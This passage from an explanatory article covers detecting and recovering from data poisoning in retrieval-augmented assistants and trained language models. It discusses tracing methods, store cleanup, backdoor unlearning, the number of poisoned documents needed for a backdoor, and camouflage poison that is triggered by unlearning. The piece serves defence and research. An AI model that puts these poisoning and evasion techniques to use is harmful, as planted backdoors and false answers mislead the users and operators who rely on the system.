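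On Natural Questions, 0.3% to 13% of the characters it marked were not part of the planted text, depending on the attack. On MS MARCO, a noisier set of web questions, the figure reached 23%. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini declined to answer 88% to 97% of the attacked questions, so there was usually no false answer to trace. Declining is safer than giving a wrong interval, but the customer still gets no help.

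Cui and Liu assume that users report errors honestly. An attacker could report the correct answer, "three years", as a mistake. RAGForensics does not check whether the reported answer is true, so it would probably flag the manufacturer's manual. An employee should therefore confirm that an answer is wrong before the system deletes its sources.

### Tracing before anyone complains

TRACE, the detector that Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, can run before the model answers. It measures how strongly each token in a retrieved passage affects the probability that the model will begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". For token i, with embedding xᵢ, this influence is

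‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖

where y is the opening phrase and ∇ is the gradient with respect to xᵢ. The value is large if a slight change to the token's embedding would change the probability a lot.

At the balanced setting, TRACE keeps words or phrases among the most influential in at least four of the five passages. It then repeats the calculation with each of these as y, and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur in at least three passages. This setting detected 88% of poisoned retrievals, with the 13% false-alarm rate given earlier. If one question in 100 is under attack, only about 6% of alarms are real, by the earlier formula for rare poison. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE for initial screening, with a further check before the operator blocks anything.

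With looser thresholds, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of poisoned retrievals, while RAGForensics detected 85% to 99% on the same models. TRACE took about one second per question with two of the models and nine seconds with the third, while RAGForensics took 5 to 17 seconds. But looser thresholds can only add to false alarms. TRACE also needs access to the model's parameters, which commercial services rarely give, and it can miss an attack that relies on a single planted passage.

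An alarm helps with recovery because it often reveals the attacker's answer, which the operator can then search for across the whole store. At the balanced setting, TRACE identified at least part of that answer in 81% of cases.

### Cleaning a retrieval store

A complaint about gas cylinders leads the operator only to the passages that affect questions about gas cylinders. If the same attacker also planted false advice on flares and fire extinguishers, those passages stay in the store. The operator can look for them by checking what else came from the same account, website or upload. A hash search finds exact copies of the traced document, and an embedding search can find reworded ones. Signed processing logs can show which summaries and other derived files used the document.

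After correcting or deleting a passage, the operator should rerun the whole system, including the search. Cui and Liu point out that editing a passage changes its embedding and can change its rank. The wrong answer might disappear only because the edited passage no longer reaches the top five, and a slightly different question could bring it back.

If the operator can't identify every poisoned document, restoring an earlier copy of the index may be safer. The newest backup is normally the best one after a disk failure because restoring it loses the least work, but after poisoning it probably contains the poison too, so the operator needs the last backup made before the poison arrived. If the poison arrived three weeks before anyone noticed and the operator keeps backups for only two weeks, every backup is contaminated.

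Rolling back also removes honest documents added since then, possibly including a manufacturer's safety notice. Someone has to check those documents and add them again. If d days have passed since the poison arrived and the store takes in n documents a day, that means checking

n × d

documents. The shop replaces about 20 documents a month, so three weeks' worth is roughly 14, and one employee can read them in an afternoon. A company that adds 5,000 a day would have 105,000 to check. It might do better to delete the documents it can trace and roll back only the part of the index that covers the affected subject.

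### Removing poison from a trained model

Correcting the training data does not fix a model already trained on the poisoned version. Repeating post-training on clean data is unlikely to be enough either, because the strongest backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived it.

To remove the poison from the data, the developer has to find the documents that caused the behaviour. This can be easy if they share an unusual string. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents all contained a command with the address of the attacker's server, so once someone had seen an agent use that command, a text search would find them. A document that gives a false servicing interval has no such marker, and the indirect poison that Bouaziz and colleagues designed never contains the behaviour. *Data attribution* methods estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, often by comparing gradients.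 They might find such documents in principle, but they would have to check billions of candidates.

*Machine unlearning* tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, known as the *forget set*, without retraining it. Poisoning is a demanding test because the model has to lose a behaviour, not just stop repeating a text. In a 2025 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues, cited in *Position* (2026), the forget set contained only poison. Existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour, across several kinds of attack and model.

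A real developer would usually know less than these experiments assume. *RapidUn* (2025), for example, takes its forget set from examples the researchers poisoned themselves, and also prepares a version of each with the correct answer. After a real attack, the developer would have to find the poisoned examples first.

*Gradient ascent*, a simple unlearning method, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to make chosen examples less likely. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that gradient ascent damaged the model's parameters indiscriminately, and proposes an alternative for backdoors whose trigger the developer doesn't know. The developer teaches the model a new, harmless association, then removes it with a gentler method that rotates embeddings. This is supposed to remove the unknown backdoor too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also aims to remove backdoors with unknown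 triggers.

Older repair methods look for the backdoor inside the model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes two. Neural Cleanse (2019) uses optimisation to reconstruct possible triggers, then repairs the model. Fine-Pruning (2018) deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, since the backdoor may depend on them, then trains the model a little more. Triggers are harder to reconstruct in text than in images, because a program can adjust a pixel gradually but has to swap a whole token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token triggers.

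Attackers can also exploit unlearning itself. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), another survey, describes an attacker who adds poison together with *camouflage* examples that hide its effect. The poison starts to work when the developer unlearns the camouflage, which the attacker could arrange by asking for that data to be erased. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that poisoned data can also make unlearning much slower. The paper compares this to denial of service, since the attack makes the cleanup tool less available.

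### Retraining from scratch

Training a new model without the poison is the most reliable remedy if the developer has found enough of it. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, note that retraining fails when some poison remains unidentified, because the new model learns the trigger again. They propose a way to make a model unlearn a trigger when only part of the poison has been identified. Their method lowered the model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method it builds on.

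The results of Souly and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a developer has to find. Their gibberish backdoor worked with 250 documents but not with 100. If the attacker planted k documents, leaving no more than 100 means finding a share of at least

1 − 100/k

To reduce the poisoned documents to the threshold of 100, a defender must remove 60% of them if the attacker planted 250, 90% if the attacker planted 1,000 and 99% if the attacker planted 10,000. An attacker can therefore make recovery harder by planting far more documents than the attack needs. The threshold comes from one kind of backdoor and may be lower for others.

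Retraining is also slow. Hu and colleagues' largest model took 72 chip-days to pretrain. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with 40 billion parameters, trained on as much text as Olmo 3's pretraining mix, would need about 590 times as much computation. That would take 1,000 of the same chips about six weeks.

A developer who saved checkpoints might not have to restart training from the beginning. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly through the training data, a checkpoint from 40% of the way through would have been trained on about 100 of them. The developer could clean the remaining data and continue from there. Nobody has shown that this works, and a model already trained on 100 poisoned documents may need fewer new ones to learn the backdoor later.

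Whichever method the developer uses, the repaired model needs testing with the trigger, if anyone knows it. If the model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so a thousand passes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

### Stopping or continuing

When a check fails, the operator has to decide whether to keep taking in new data. Stopping protects integrity but costs availability, because the shop's assistant can't use a safety notice that arrives during the pause. Continuing keeps the assistant up to date but may let more poison in. If p is the chance that the new data is poisoned, H the harm it would do and D the cost of the delay, stopping is worthwhile when

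p × H > D

Only 6% of TRACE's alarms are real, so withholding a flagged answer makes sense only if a poisoned answer would do more than about 16 times as much harm as a delayed one. That is plausible for answers about life jackets but not for restaurant recommendations. A developer assembling a training corpus can usually wait, since the crawls are often months old already.

A rule that always stops the pipeline when a document fails a check also lets attackers easily cause an outage by submitting documents they know will fail.

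Operators can avoid a complete stop by using *quarantine*, holding suspicious documents outside the index while the rest go through. This reduces D, because only the suspicious documents are late. Meanwhile, the assistant can keep answering from the last index that passed the checks. Someone still has to review the quarantined documents, since some will be genuine.

*Delayed inclusion* holds back all new documents for a fixed time, which reduces p if somebody corrects the errors in the meantime. The shop could save the club's page on Monday, fetch it again a week later and accept it only if the two versions match. If the club had noticed the false interval and restored the old text by then, the shop would reject the altered copy. This also delays every legitimate update by a week, so the shop might exempt notices with a valid signature from the manufacturer.

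Versioned snapshots reduce H by making a bad decision easier to reverse. If the shop saves a dated copy of the index before each update, it can accept a doubtful batch and restore the earlier copy if the batch turns out to be poisoned. Snapshots work much better for a search index than for a model, which its developer may have to retrain, so training pipelines have more reason to stop when a check fails. When nobody can guarantee clean data, operators can contain the damage by limiting what a deployed agent may do, for example by requiring a person's approval before it runs a downloaded program.
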